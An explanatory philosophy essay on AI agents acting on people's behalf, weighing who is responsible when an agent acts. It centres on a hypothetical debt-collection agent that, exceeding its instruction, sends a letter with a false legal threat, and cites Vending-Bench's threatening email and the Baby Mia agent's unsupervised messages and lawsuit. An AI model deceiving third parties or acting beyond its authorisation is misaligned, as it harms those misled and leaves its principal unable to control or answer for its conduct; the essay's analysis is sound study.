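# AI Systems as Surrogate Agents: Acting in a Person's Place, and What It Does to Agency, Responsibility and Authorship

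## What does it mean for a machine to act in a person's place?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction. Businesses and individuals now use these systems to answer email, book travel, run advertising and chase debts. Much of this is work that people used to do on someone else's behalf, as a clerk does for an employer or a broker for an investor. When software takes over the work, it is natural to say that it acts in the clerk's or the broker's place. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers dispute how far this description holds, and the answer affects whose act it is when the software does something and who is responsible for it.

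### Agents, principals and instruments

The word "agent" has different meanings in different fields. In philosophy, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers usually mean intentional action, which is done for a reason, rather than action in the broad sense in which acid acts on metal. In law and commerce, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else. A stockbroker is an agent in both senses, while a man who sells his own shares is an agent only in the philosophical sense. Engineers borrowed the word for software, and their use of it leaves open whether an AI agent is an agent in either of the older senses.

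The philosopher Brey (2014) finds that most definitions of a moral agent stress the same features. A moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect it to keep to moral standards, and it is responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. By these definitions, only rational adult humans are moral agents, so a two-year-old who pulls a vase off a table is not yet one, even though she has done something.

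The principal is the person or body on whose behalf a commercial agent acts. Delegation means giving someone a task and some choice over how to do it. An employer who tells a messenger to get a customer to pay delegates far more than one who gives him a sealed envelope and an address, which leaves him almost no choice. An instrument is a thing through which a person carries out her own action, so what it does counts as her doing. When she signs a cheque with a pen, for example, the signing is her action, not the pen's.

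A surrogate agent acts on behalf of another person, pursuing that person's interests with some discretion and within the limits of a role. *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, by the ethicists Johnson and Powers, gives stockbrokers, lawyers and performers' managers as examples. The client authorises the agent to do a range of things, supplies information, and can sue if the agent's work falls below a certain standard of diligence. Surrogates have interests of their own, but when they act as surrogates their interest is in fulfilling the role. The paper offers this relationship as a model for computer programs that act for their users.

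### How an AI agent works

Most present-day AI agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Because the model by itself can only write, engineers surround it with software that turns some of its writing into actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes a "harness", which translates the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input, from a "scaffold", which gives the model access to particular tools. A tool may be as simple as a calculator or as open-ended as a whole desktop computer, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The user states a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as opening a customer's file. The harness carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next one. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or reaches a limit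 on the number of rounds. The whole loop takes only 18 lines of code in the prototype that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes.

Nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance. The agent works in a loop that lets it try one approach, detect that it has failed and try another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* does not count a system without this loop as an agent. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a controller that translates intent into procedures. The user supplies the intent but may never see or approve the procedures.

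### Ana's invoice

Ana owns a small firm. A customer's invoice is long overdue, so she tells an AI agent with access to her accounts and email to recover the money. The agent sends two reminders, but no payment arrives. It then writes to the customer that Ana's firm has hired a lawyer and will file a claim in court on Friday. Both statements are false. Ana did not ask for a threat and has not read the message. She learns of it when the customer calls her.

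The story is plausible, since lenders already use AI agents to collect debts. Futurism's *Debt Collectors Are Being Replaced With AI Agents*, which draws on reporting by Wired, says that one start-up handles more than 2.5 million debt calls a month, and that a voice agent pursued a Seattle man over a $266 dispute he had already settled. AI models have also made legal threats. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test in which language models ran a simulated business, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sent an email demanding a bank transfer and offering a choice between "COMPLETE FINANCIAL RESTORATION OR TOTAL LEGAL DESTRUCTION". That was an older model in a very bad run of a simulation, and few debtors would have taken the email seriously, whereas Ana's problem is that the debtor believes the letter.

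A closer parallel comes from South Carolina, where Joe Thomas, who makes epoxy countertops, gave an agent called Baby Mia access to his company's Facebook pages. Meta, whose platform the agent ran on, suspended the pages. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000*, citing the news site 404 Media, relays Thomas's account that the agent then sent more than 100 messages on his behalf to a senator's office, federal regulators, journalists and Meta itself, and that he personally sent very few, if any. According to etailment's *Metas KI-Agent Baby Mia verklagt Meta auf 75.000 Dollar* (2026), the agent also threatened Meta with legal action and filed the suit. Thomas went along with all this, so whether he stands behind the messages is much less in question than it is for Ana. The headlines still differ on who is suing, since the German one names the agent and the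 British one names a businessman whom the agent helps.

To see what the AI agent changes, keep Ana's letter the same, word for word, and vary only how it came about.

Suppose first that Ana uses a mail-merge program, which copies a template and fills in names and sums from a list, and that she types the threat into the template herself. The program does what she set it to do. Ana has threatened the debtor and lied to him, and it would be pointless for him to complain about the program.

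Suppose Ana gives a human clerk the same instruction she gave the AI agent, and he comes up with the threat himself. He knows there is no lawyer, and he could have written an honest third reminder but chose not to. The debtor will still complain to Ana, because the letter carries her firm's name, and may fault her for hiring badly or pressing too hard for results. But the clerk is the one who lied. Ana can ask him why he did it, and he owes her an answer.

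The AI agent's letter came about much as the clerk's did. Ana set a goal and left the means open, and the agent used a threat as one of them. The aftermath looks more like the mail-merge case. Ana can demand an explanation and the agent will produce one, perhaps with an apology, but it has no job to lose and nobody thinks the letter will trouble it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), most philosophers agree that present computers are not moral agents, if that means that we could hold them morally responsible. Some writers conclude that a letter like this can leave a responsibility gap, a case in which someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. Others reply that the agent is just a more elaborate instrument and that the letter is Ana's.

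### Taking over a task and taking over a position

People often confuse two things that a machine might take over from the clerk. His task was to write letters that bring in money. He also held a moral position: he owed Ana diligence and the debtor honesty, he could refuse an improper order, and he had to answer for what he wrote. Software that writes letters as well as he did has taken over his task, but whether it has also taken over his position is a separate question that requires different evidence. Ana can check whether the software does the task by counting the invoices it recovers, though no such count would show that it owes anybody an honest letter.

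An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains why the confusion is so easy to make. When computers take over work from people who were responsible for doing it and for any harm it caused, the responsibility seems to move too. The entry calls this an illusion, and uses the philosopher John Ladd's 1989 wording to say that people think they have "delegated" or "abdicated" their decision-making powers to computers. The illusion is especially strong with "closed-loop" systems, which make decisions and act on them without human oversight, whereas "open-loop" systems only make recommendations. Ana's agent was closed-loop. If it had shown her each draft and waited for her approval, she would have read the threat, and few people would be tempted to say that the machine had decided to send it.

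The word "illusion", though, presupposes that a machine cannot hold the position, and the distinction between task and position does not prove that. John Sullins, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, argued in 2006 that a robot would be a full moral agent if it could carry out a nurse's duties and understood its role and responsibilities in the health system. Even he requires the robot to understand the role as well as perform the duties.

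The position does not always stay with the person who used to do the work. In a number of countries, computers now largely decide student loans, social benefits and speeding fines, and the officials whom citizens meet have little room to change the result. According to an analysis by Bovens and Zouridis, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, responsibility for those decisions has passed to the managers and computer experts who convert the law into algorithms. These people now hold the position, although the machine does the task. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* asks designers to plan for both by distributing tasks well between people and machines and designating which responsibilities fall to the people.

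The word "autonomous" adds to the difficulty because it has two meanings. Engineers use it to mean working without moment-to-moment human control (operational autonomy), while moral philosophers use it to mean governing one's own conduct by reasons one can call one's own (moral autonomy). Ana's agent plainly had operational autonomy when it sent the letter, but that doesn't show whether it had moral autonomy.

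### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is just as ambiguous. Much of the writing on computers and responsibility builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's list of the word's senses.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about, and it does not imply fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. As owner, Ana has a duty to make sure her firm's letters are honest, and she had that duty before anything went wrong.

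A person is answerable when others may properly call on her to explain and justify what happened. The debtor who rings Ana is asking her to do this, and she owes him an explanation even if it clears her. (Philosophers have also given "answerability" several narrower meanings.) Blameworthiness is more demanding. A blameworthy person has done wrong without an adequate excuse, and others have grounds to hold it against her.

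Legal liability concerns who must pay or be punished, and it can fall on someone who is not at fault. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, a ruling that IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* connects with an old maxim that whoever acts through another acts personally. Contracts can also shift liability. One large AI provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a clause may determine who pays, but it cannot make a blameless customer blameworthy. The computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum similarly urged people to keep accountability separate from liability to compensate, because finding someone to pay is no substitute for examining what everyone involved did.

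Applied to the three letters, these kinds of responsibility fall roughly as follows.

| | Mail-merge letter | Clerk's letter | AI agent's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Ana and the program | Ana and the clerk | Ana, the agent and its developer |
| Role responsibility | Ana | Ana and the clerk | Ana and the developer; for the agent, an open question |
| Answerability | Ana | The clerk, and Ana for her firm | Ana; how much the developer must explain is open |
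| Blameworthiness | Ana | The clerk; Ana too if she was careless | An open question |
| Legal liability | Ana or her firm | Probably the firm, perhaps the clerk | Probably Ana or her firm |

### When is Ana to blame?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions: the person helped cause the outcome and had some control over it, knew or could consider the possible consequences, and was free to choose. Ana started the agent and gave it her email account, so the letter would not exist without her, although she neither worded nor sent it. She did not know about the threat, and it is hard to say whether she should have foreseen that a system told to get money might bluff. Nobody forced her to use the agent or to let it send letters she had not read.

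Her case is hardest to judge on knowledge, partly because what people are expected to know changes as they gain experience. The same entry describes a programmer who released a "worm", a piece of code that copies itself, onto the early internet as an experiment. It spread far faster than he had expected. Because worms were new, the computer ethicist Batya Friedman asked in 1990 whether he had really been negligent, but nobody would accept the same excuse today.

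Ana's excuse is weakening in the same way. By November 2026 Dickinson Wright was warning business clients that an agent given a task and access to their accounts will sometimes complete it in ways they would never have approved. The firm's examples were mostly break-ins by uncontrolled agents, which have little in common with a letter about an unpaid bill. A small-business owner couldn't learn from them how often an office assistant invents a lawyer, but she would learn enough to ask to see the letters before they went out.

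## Is an AI agent still an instrument?

Someone who says that the threatening letter is simply Ana's is relying on an old and widespread view of technology, which philosophers call the instrumental account. It holds that the things people make are means to ends that come from people, so people remain responsible for what happens through those things. An AI agent can do far more than a pen, but on this account the difference doesn't affect who must answer for the letter.

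The "therefore" in the third claim holds only if we also assume that the means is not the kind of thing that could itself be responsible. A clerk's work is also a means to ends that Ana chose, yet he is to blame for his lie. The assumption is obviously true of a pen, but whether it is true of an AI agent is the point in dispute.

### From the look-out man to the jet aircraft

Aristotle gives an early version of the account in *Politics*. He divides instruments into living and lifeless ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. In a household, the slave is an instrument that ranks above all the others. Aristotle uses the comparison to defend slavery, and even calls the slave a part of the master, "a living but separated part of his bodily frame". He also imagines tools that could work unaided, "obeying or anticipating the will of others",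 and says that if shuttles wove by themselves, masters would not need slaves.

For Aristotle, an instrument can have a mind. A ship's look-out is the pilot's instrument, but the pilot will still blame him if he falls asleep at his post. Calling someone an instrument in this sense describes his role in another person's plans and leaves open whether he can be at fault. Modern versions of the account need more than this.

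In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing later discussed her remark as an objection to machine intelligence. According to Gunkel (2017), in *Mind the gap*, people have often used it to deny that computers act independently. The remark is a factual claim about where a machine's behaviour comes from, so it could be true of Babbage's engine but false of a later machine.

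The name of the account goes back to Martin Heidegger. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he combines two everyday statements, that technology is a means and that it is a human activity, into what he calls the "instrumental and anthropological definition". He finds it "uncannily correct" even for power plants and jet aircraft. A radar station is less simple than a weather vane, but people still built it for a purpose. But he thinks a correct definition can miss what matters most about modern technology, and he goes on to reject this one as inadequate.

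In 1991 the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, whom Gunkel quotes, described the instrumental account as the most widely accepted view of technology. On this view, as he summarized it, tools are ready to serve their users' purposes and are "neutral", with no values of their own. Neutrality is an additional claim, which one of the account's most capable defenders gave up.

### Designer, artefact and user

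In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson, who co-wrote the paper on surrogate agents, argues that computers are "moral entities" but not moral agents. They are not moral agents because they lack an intention to act that arises from freedom, one of her five conditions for action. They are moral entities because designers have built them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and the choice of responses matters morally. She calls this built-in readiness to respond the artefact's "intentionality". A thrown stick also behaves predictably, but nobody chose how it would behave.

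When a computer system does something, three kinds of intentionality are at work, which Johnson calls a triad: the designer's, the system's and the user's. The system's intentionality would not exist without the designer, and it has no effect until a user activates the system.

Johnson first tests the idea on a landmine. Soldiers bury it during a battle, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. Nobody was operating the mine, and neither its designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child. Johnson still rejects the view that the mine acted by itself, because people designed it to explode under pressure and put it in that field. Their intentions explain why it was there and why it went off, and thinking of it as an independent natural object would hide this.

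Her next case is closer to an AI agent. A program searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each one and reports back to its user. It also learns which techniques work best on which kinds of machine, so after a while neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson argues that the learning doesn't change anything: "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." The program is one part of an action, along with what the designer and the user do. If they don't know what the program will do, they are simply taking a risk, and they should be careful about what they release.

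On Johnson's account, both Ana and the system's developer had a part in the letter. The developer built a system that was ready to write persuasive letters and could send them without approval, and Ana used it on a debtor. This account improves on the idea of a neutral tool, which would put all the attention on Ana.

Johnson's examples are easier than Ana's case in one respect, though, because somebody wanted the kind of harm that resulted, even if they had a different victim in mind. Landmines are made to kill and maim, and Johnson's program is made to break into computers. Ana wanted a customer to pay a genuine debt. Only the risk she took connects her to the lie, and whether she was wrong to take it depends on what she could have known. The triad establishes that there are people behind the letter, but a separate argument is needed to show that any of them did wrong.

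### Learning and programming

The claim "It learns as it was programmed to learn" is less clear than it looks, especially for the language models inside today's AI agents. Engineers write a training procedure and choose a large body of data, but they do not write out the model's behaviour as a list of rules. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output scores well.

Gunkel uses two earlier systems to show the difficulty. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. It had learned from records of expert games and from playing against itself. Thore Graepel, one of its creators, said that his team made the data sets and the training algorithms but that the moves were "out of our hands". Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned partly from the people who wrote to it on social networks. Within a day of its launch, some of them had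 taught it to post racist abuse, which its programmers had not intended.

Johnson's sentence could mean that the learning follows a procedure people wrote. That is true of AlphaGo, Tay and the model Ana uses. It could also mean that the system ends up doing what people programmed it to do, which is false of Tay. Lovelace's remark also fails, at least if it means that people must know what they are ordering. DeepMind's engineers could not have ordered AlphaGo's moves, because they did not know them.

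The weaker meaning is usually enough for Johnson. She grants that designers and users may not know what their program does, and she needs only that people started the process and chose its conditions. But she also says that an artefact's intentionality is what its designers put into it, and some of Tay's intentionality came from strangers on Twitter.

The triad therefore has too few members. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how one group may choose the data and define the task, another may pick the type of model, developers train and compare many versions, and yet another group monitors the system after release. Many projects also start from a general-purpose model trained by a different company, which has many contributors of its own. A tendency to bluff in letters about debts could enter at any of these points without anyone intending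 it. The paper treats tracing such harms as a difficult but solvable technical problem. If that is right, a trained system's behaviour can still be traced to people, but to several groups of them instead of a single designer.

Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, offers a different defence in *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025). Rehak says that systems such as ChatGPT receive their purposes from outside, and that their answers vary only because developers chose to build in some randomness.

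He is right that developers choose the randomness, but it accounts for only part of the surprise. If a developer switched it off, Ana's agent would write much the same letter every time. The developer still couldn't tell from the program's code that the letter would contain a threat, and would have to run the agent to find out. The letter is hard to foresee mainly because of the agent's training.

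Rehak's point about purposes holds up better, since Ana did set the goal. But nothing was wrong with that goal. The threat and the lie were in the means, which the agent's output determined. The claim that ends come from people can therefore be true here without explaining where the wrong came from.

### The computer as scapegoat

Many defenders of the instrumental account worry about what will happen if people abandon it. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability: the large number of people behind any system, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, software companies' freedom from liability for what they own, and blaming the computer. Her examples of the last included a bank clerk explaining an error and a student excusing a late paper. She argued that once people have one explanation, they underestimate the part that human beings played, and nobody has to answer for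 the harm. She also likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps to cause the death but intends nothing.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which Nissenbaum later wrote with Cooper and other colleagues, argues that machine learning makes it more tempting to blame the computer, because developers describe their systems as intelligent, which suggests that the systems could be at fault. Even the well-meant slogan "accountable algorithms" assigns the duty to account for harm to the algorithm, and so takes attention away from the people who built it or run it. Johnson similarly worries that people who think technology develops by a logic of its own will not try to change its direction, and will get worse designs as a result.

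Microsoft's handling of its chatbot Tay illustrates this kind of excuse. The company first blamed a "coordinated effort" by users. Later that week Peter Lee, the head of its research division, apologised for the posts, but on Gunkel's reading Microsoft accepted responsibility only for failing to foresee them. Gunkel takes this as evidence that the instrumental account is becoming less tenable. It could equally be a reason to enforce the account, since Microsoft had chosen to release a chatbot that learned from strangers in public and had an obvious interest in blaming somebody else for the result.

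Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that 83 per cent attributed decisions or intentions to computers, while 21 per cent, about six students, consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. So even people with technical training can make the mistake of blaming the computer, if it is a mistake. But most of the students who spoke of computers this way did not consistently blame them, which suggests that a person can do so without making machines scapegoats. The sample was small, and the students were talking about the computers of thirty years ago.

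The scapegoat argument is weak as an argument about what AI agents are. It rests on the claim that calling them agents would have bad effects, which could be true even if the description were accurate. Blaming one party also doesn't excuse another. When the human clerk lies, Ana still has to explain what went wrong at her firm. The word "tool" can serve as an excuse too. A company that sells an AI agent as a mere tool can blame the customer for whatever goes wrong, much as one provider's terms made its customers "solely responsible". The argument is much stronger as practical advice. Someone who hears that the AI did it should ask who built it, who switched it on and who was supposed to be checking.

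### The tool view in 2025

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025) calls this view erroneous in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute. She describes three ways of talking about AI (as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool) and defends the third. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, and that machines currently cannot do these things.

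The essay offers little support for that last point and says much more about the effects of each way of talking. Margaryan thinks that calling a machine a collaborator blurs the difference between persons and artefacts. She also says that AI should remain firmly under human control. Many people who think that AI agents really are agents would agree, and might be even more anxious to keep that control. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was more open about making a proposal when she titled a paper "Robots Should Be Slaves". According to Gunkel, she argues that people are entirely responsible for robots because they make them, own them and determine their goals. Her title revives Aristotle's comparison, but with a robot in place of the human slave.

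The philosopher David Holtgrave gives a more developed argument in *An Agent or a Tool?*, also from 2025. He accepts that an AI program can be called some kind of agent, but doubts that the description is useful when a human agent is also involved. His main example is a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first the robot manages single lines and spoils anything complicated. The painter gradually learns what to ask for and what to expect, until the robot is as familiar as a brush. A bystander watching them work will say that the robot made the picture, but the painter, who knows how to get each result, will say that she made it with a robot.

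According to Holtgrave, the bystander sees a second agent only because he lacks the painter's practical knowledge. If someone doesn't understand how to use a toaster and it burns her hair, saying that the toaster acted explains nothing. Holtgrave considers the objection that AI models are black boxes whose workings nobody can follow, and replies that photographers learn to get the pictures they want without knowing the physics of a camera. Another objection is that the same request to an AI program can produce different results. But an artist can use chance on purpose, as the Dadaists did, and a person who throws dice does not share the act with the dice.

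He supports the tool view with Heidegger's analysis of tools. A hammer is a tool because it has a place among other things that people use for a purpose. Hammers are for driving nails, nails are for joining boards, and boards are for walls that keep out the weather. An AI program can have such a place too. In Ana's office, the agent is for collecting invoices, and the accounts are for tracking them.

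Unlike the painter, who stands beside the robot, looks at each canvas and decides which to exhibit, Ana uses an agent so that she does not have to read the letters. She could have learned how the agent behaves by testing it on old invoices, and with enough practice she might use it as the painter uses the robot. Until then, it may be useful for her to think of it as an agent, since Holtgrave says people may as well do so while they lack such practical knowledge.

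The argument has a deeper problem, because practical knowledge does not turn people into tools. A manager who has worked with a clerk for twenty years may know exactly when the clerk will bluff, and may give him the difficult debtors for that reason, but the clerk is still the one who lies. Holtgrave anticipates something like this objection. He concedes that a labourer on a building site can be both an agent and a tool, and says it would be implausible to attribute a failure of the building to the employer's not knowing how to use him. That seems right, but then the labourer must have something that the painter's robot lacks. Holtgrave needs to say what it is and argue that AI agents do not have it.

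### Tools and machines

Gunkel, one of the critics, objects that defenders of the account treat every piece of technology as a tool and overlook machines. He takes the distinction from Karl Marx. A worker handles a tool, but a machine, once someone has set it in motion, handles the tools itself and does the work that the worker used to do. For instance, a weaver throws a shuttle by hand, while a power loom moves the shuttle and leaves the weaver without a job.

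Gunkel's modern example is the self-driving car, which is still a car but replaces the driver. In February 2016 the American road safety regulator told Google that it would count the self-driving system as the driver under its rules, because no one in the car could drive it. Similarly, the email program and accounts that Ana's agent uses are still tools, and the agent does the job of the clerk who used them.

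He does not conclude from this that AlphaGo or Tay is a moral agent, and he thinks the instrumental account still works for lawnmowers and telephones. He also points out that AlphaGo could not answer questions about its moves, so its programmers had to explain them. Today's AI agents will produce an explanation on request, but that does not mean they are obliged to give one.

A defender of the instrumental account can accept what Marx says about work. Power looms replaced weavers, and nobody held the looms responsible for bad cloth. The looms were instruments of the mill owner, though never of the weaver. Similarly, Ana's agent takes her clerk's place but can still be Ana's instrument. The regulator's letter doesn't show that a machine that does the driver's task can also hold his moral position. It interprets a definition in the vehicle rules, and it describes the driver as "whatever (as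 opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

This reply succeeds, but it changes what the account tells us. When we blame a carpenter for a crooked joint, we assume that the way he handled the chisel explains it. If a driverless car swerves into a wall, nobody's handling explains the swerve. Somebody may have designed the car badly, tested it too little or sent it out in weather it couldn't handle. These are real faults, but they are different from bad driving, and usually someone other than the would-be driver committed them, sometimes long before the crash. So responsibility may stay with people, as the account says, but move from the person doing the work to people who weren't there when it was done.

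Gunkel also warns that strict enforcement of the account could hold back innovation. If Microsoft's engineers had expected to answer for everything Tay posted, they might have hesitated to release it. He admits that such caution could be good, since drug companies already have to test their products before selling them. People who worry about scapegoats would probably count it as the account's main advantage.

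### Technological mediation

Some philosophers take a position between seeing technologies as neutral tools and seeing them as new agents. They say that technologies mediate human action, which means that artefacts help to shape what people notice, want and do but are not moral agents themselves. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a leading defender of this view, says in a passage that Gunkel quotes that treating technologies as human agents "would be as inadequate as claiming that ethics is a solely human affair". The sociologist Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, which studies people and things as parts of one network, is a related view. F. Allan Hanson built on Latour's theory to argue that moral agency is spread over people and artefacts acting together, but he thought it unwise, for the present, to hold machines morally responsible.

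This view starts from an uncontroversial claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people generally act within systems that divide tasks between human and technical parts, and the parts affect one another. Johnson partly agrees, saying that computer systems make some actions possible and others easier, and therefore more likely.

Before Ana had an agent, chasing a late payment took her an hour and was somewhat embarrassing. She pursued only the large debts, and she softened her wording for customers she liked. Now it takes a one-sentence instruction, so she pursues everybody. She also no longer has to type "we will see you in court" herself, and typing it might have made her stop and think. The software has changed what she sets out to do as well as how she does it, and it could do this without intending anything. So the claim that ends come from people is too simple, because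 Ana's ends depend partly on the tools she has.

Mediation does not provide a way to decide who should answer for the result. Gunkel objects that people in a network can always blame another part of it. Low-ranking defendants at Nuremberg said that they were following orders, while senior American officials blamed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib on a few soldiers. After the financial crisis of 2008, he says, nobody could identify who was responsible for the collapse because the trade in mortgage securities was so complicated. Likewise, a developer could say that Ana should have read her letters, and Ana could say that the software made it too easy to skip reading them.

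However, mediation does not make both excuses valid. It can add to people's responsibility, because makers can study and change the influence of their designs. If a developer knows that most customers never change the settings, making automatic sending the default is a decision about how many letters will go out unread.

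## How does a surrogate agent differ from an instrument?

Johnson and Powers compare computers with people who act on someone else's behalf. A lawyer who negotiates a lease for a client is pursuing the client's interest in the flat rather than her own. Arguments about whether a machine is an instrument usually compare it with a person who acts for herself. Johnson and Powers observe that the debate over computers as moral agents has likewise assumed an agent with a first-person point of view, who pursues her own desires and interests within moral limits on what she may do at other people's expense. Asking whether a computer could be such an agent leads straight to disputes about intelligence and consciousness.

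### Role morality

Johnson and Powers treat the lawyer's work as surrogate agency, a distinct kind of human moral agency with its own "role morality". The role changes what the lawyer may and must do. She may argue for a client she privately thinks is in the wrong, and she must keep confidences a friend might repeat, but she still may not forge a document for the client. Johnson and Powers ask how far a surrogate may go to achieve a client's wishes, and whether acting for a client absolves her of responsibility for what she does. The forgery example suggests that it does not, at least not always. The lawyer remains responsible for meeting her obligations to other people, even though her role changes what those obligations are.

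The model understandably appeals to people who think about computers, because if we judge a surrogate by how well and how properly she serves somebody else's interests, a program's lack of its own interests doesn't rule it out from the start. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, mentions that the two of them applied the idea to tax-preparation software and even search engines. Like a human surrogate, such a program receives information from the person it serves and works within constraints towards an outcome that person wants.

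It is less clear how much the comparison proves, and Johnson and Powers have described it in different ways. In the published summary of their chapter, they say that the parallels will "reveal the moral agency of computers". Powers later wrote that neither this chapter nor an earlier joint paper had claimed that computers are genuine moral agents, although he went on to argue, on other grounds, that some could be. Johnson later called the surrogate agent a metaphor for exploring whether computer systems could have some form of responsibility.

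A modest version of the claim is easier to defend. Computers and human surrogates have similar relationships to the people they serve, so the questions we ask about a broker or a lawyer are also worth asking about a program, though the answers may differ.

### Comparing the two, feature by feature

Johnson and Powers' outline of their comparison does not include conflicts of interest or the option to refuse or resign. The table adds both because they matter a great deal in human roles.

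| Feature | Human surrogate | Computer, on the surrogate model | Does a present AI agent change this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The client hires him for a range of activities | The user puts the program into operation to get an outcome she wants | Yes. Access to her accounts lets it do far more than she had in mind |
| Discretion | He chooses how to proceed within the role | It works within constraints | Yes. It works out many of its own steps |
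| Information about the client | He often has to gather it and keep it up to date | It depends on the program and the user | Partly. It can look things up, but the duty to do so stays with people |
| Confidentiality | He has to judge whom to tell | Could a program "know" when to release information? | Partly. It can turn down suspicious requests, but people can trick it |
| Diligence | The client can sue over poor work | Computer agents need standards, perhaps before anyone uses them | Not much. People still have to set and enforce the standards |
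| Loyalty | He puts the client's interests before his own | It works towards the user's interests | No. It has no income or career to put second |
| Conflicts of interest | He has to avoid or disclose them | Not in the outline | Yes. The conflict may lie with the company that made it |
| Refusing or resigning | He can do either, often at a cost | Not in the outline | Partly. It can decline a request but has no post to leave |

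A person who hires an estate agent can leave a lot unsaid because they both know what the job involves. Once the agent has the keys to her house, he knows that he may show it to buyers but may not hold a party there. Access to software does not come with that understanding. When Ana connected the AI agent to her email, it became able to send any message to anyone, but its only authority was her instruction about an unpaid invoice. A language model has learned a good deal from its training about how people collect debts, which fills some of the gap, but what it learned may include the lies that some debt collectors tell.

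Discretion has changed the most since 2008. Tax software asks a fixed list of questions and applies fixed rules to the answers, whereas an AI agent works out its own steps. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, uses the example of a driverless taxi to explain why people want this. A passenger who had to specify every action would have little use for the taxi, and it must sometimes avoid an accident too quickly to consult anyone. The paper adds that human control shrinks as the system's autonomy grows. Ana also accepts less control in exchange for not having to specify every step.

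AI agents can now also gather information themselves, though the responsibility for gathering it still lies with people. Johnson and Powers note that human surrogates are often responsible for gathering and updating the information they need, whereas a computer's information is only as good as the program and the user make it. Ana's agent can open the customer's file by itself and might notice that the invoice went to an old address. If it doesn't check, the complaint will go to Ana for not telling it to, or to the developer for building an agent that skips the file.

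Johnson and Powers ask whether a program could "know" when it is appropriate to give up confidential information about a client, perhaps to a government or a marketing agency. Tax software doesn't need this judgement if it sends data only where its programmers told it to, but an AI agent that answers email needs it constantly. Suppose someone who claims to be the debtor's accountant asks for Ana's bank records. A sensible clerk would telephone the debtor. An AI agent might refuse or ask Ana, but a cleverly worded message might also get it to send the records.

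Since clients can sue human surrogates who are careless or exceed their authority, Johnson and Powers suggest developing similar standards for computer agents. The table of contents of the book containing their chapter, *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy* (2008), lists incompetence and misbehaviour separately, and any such standard would have to cover both. An agent that sends Ana's reminder to the wrong customer is incompetent, while one that invents a lawyer is misbehaving but may be very good at collecting debts. The second agent could score well on a standard that measured only the money collected.

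A program could be more reliable than a human broker without being loyal. A broker may be tempted to recommend the shares that pay him the highest commission, and loyalty means resisting that temptation. A program has no use for a commission, so it has no temptation to resist.

The developer may be the one who is tempted instead. If it has a deal with a payment company, it could build agents that steer every debtor towards that company's service. The agent would gain nothing from this, and Ana might never find out. With a human broker, she would at least know whose motives to worry about. Another conflict arises if the debtor uses the same model to write his reply. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, points out that lawyers in some legal systems are not allowed to represent clients whose interests conflict. Two copies of a model need not share what each side has told them, so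 secrets may be less likely to leak than in a law firm, but both sides would still depend on the same company.

A clerk who is ordered to lie can refuse, and he can resign if his employer insists, though he may lose something by doing either. Developers now train AI models to decline some requests, so Ana's agent might refuse if she told it to invent a lawyer. The debtor would benefit just as he would from an honest clerk. However, Ana could rephrase the request or switch to another company's agent within minutes, and the first agent would lose nothing. Its refusal alone doesn't show whether it is making a judgement of its own or only following the developer's policy, which is a question about moral autonomy.

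### Three conceptions of agency

Johnson returned to these questions with Merel Noorman in *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency* (2014), which argues that people who call artefacts agents may have any of three conceptions of agency in mind, and that confusing them causes problems.

On the conception of agency that Johnson and Noorman call causal efficacy, an artefact is an agent if it makes a difference to what happens. Playpens help to keep children safe, and landmines help to kill people. Artefacts can be moral agents in this sense, which means only that they affect outcomes that matter morally. Johnson and Noorman insist that artefacts have these effects only in combination with people. Johnson's refrigerator keeps its temperature without her help, but she has to plug it in and pay the electricity bill, and the power company's employees have to turn up for work.

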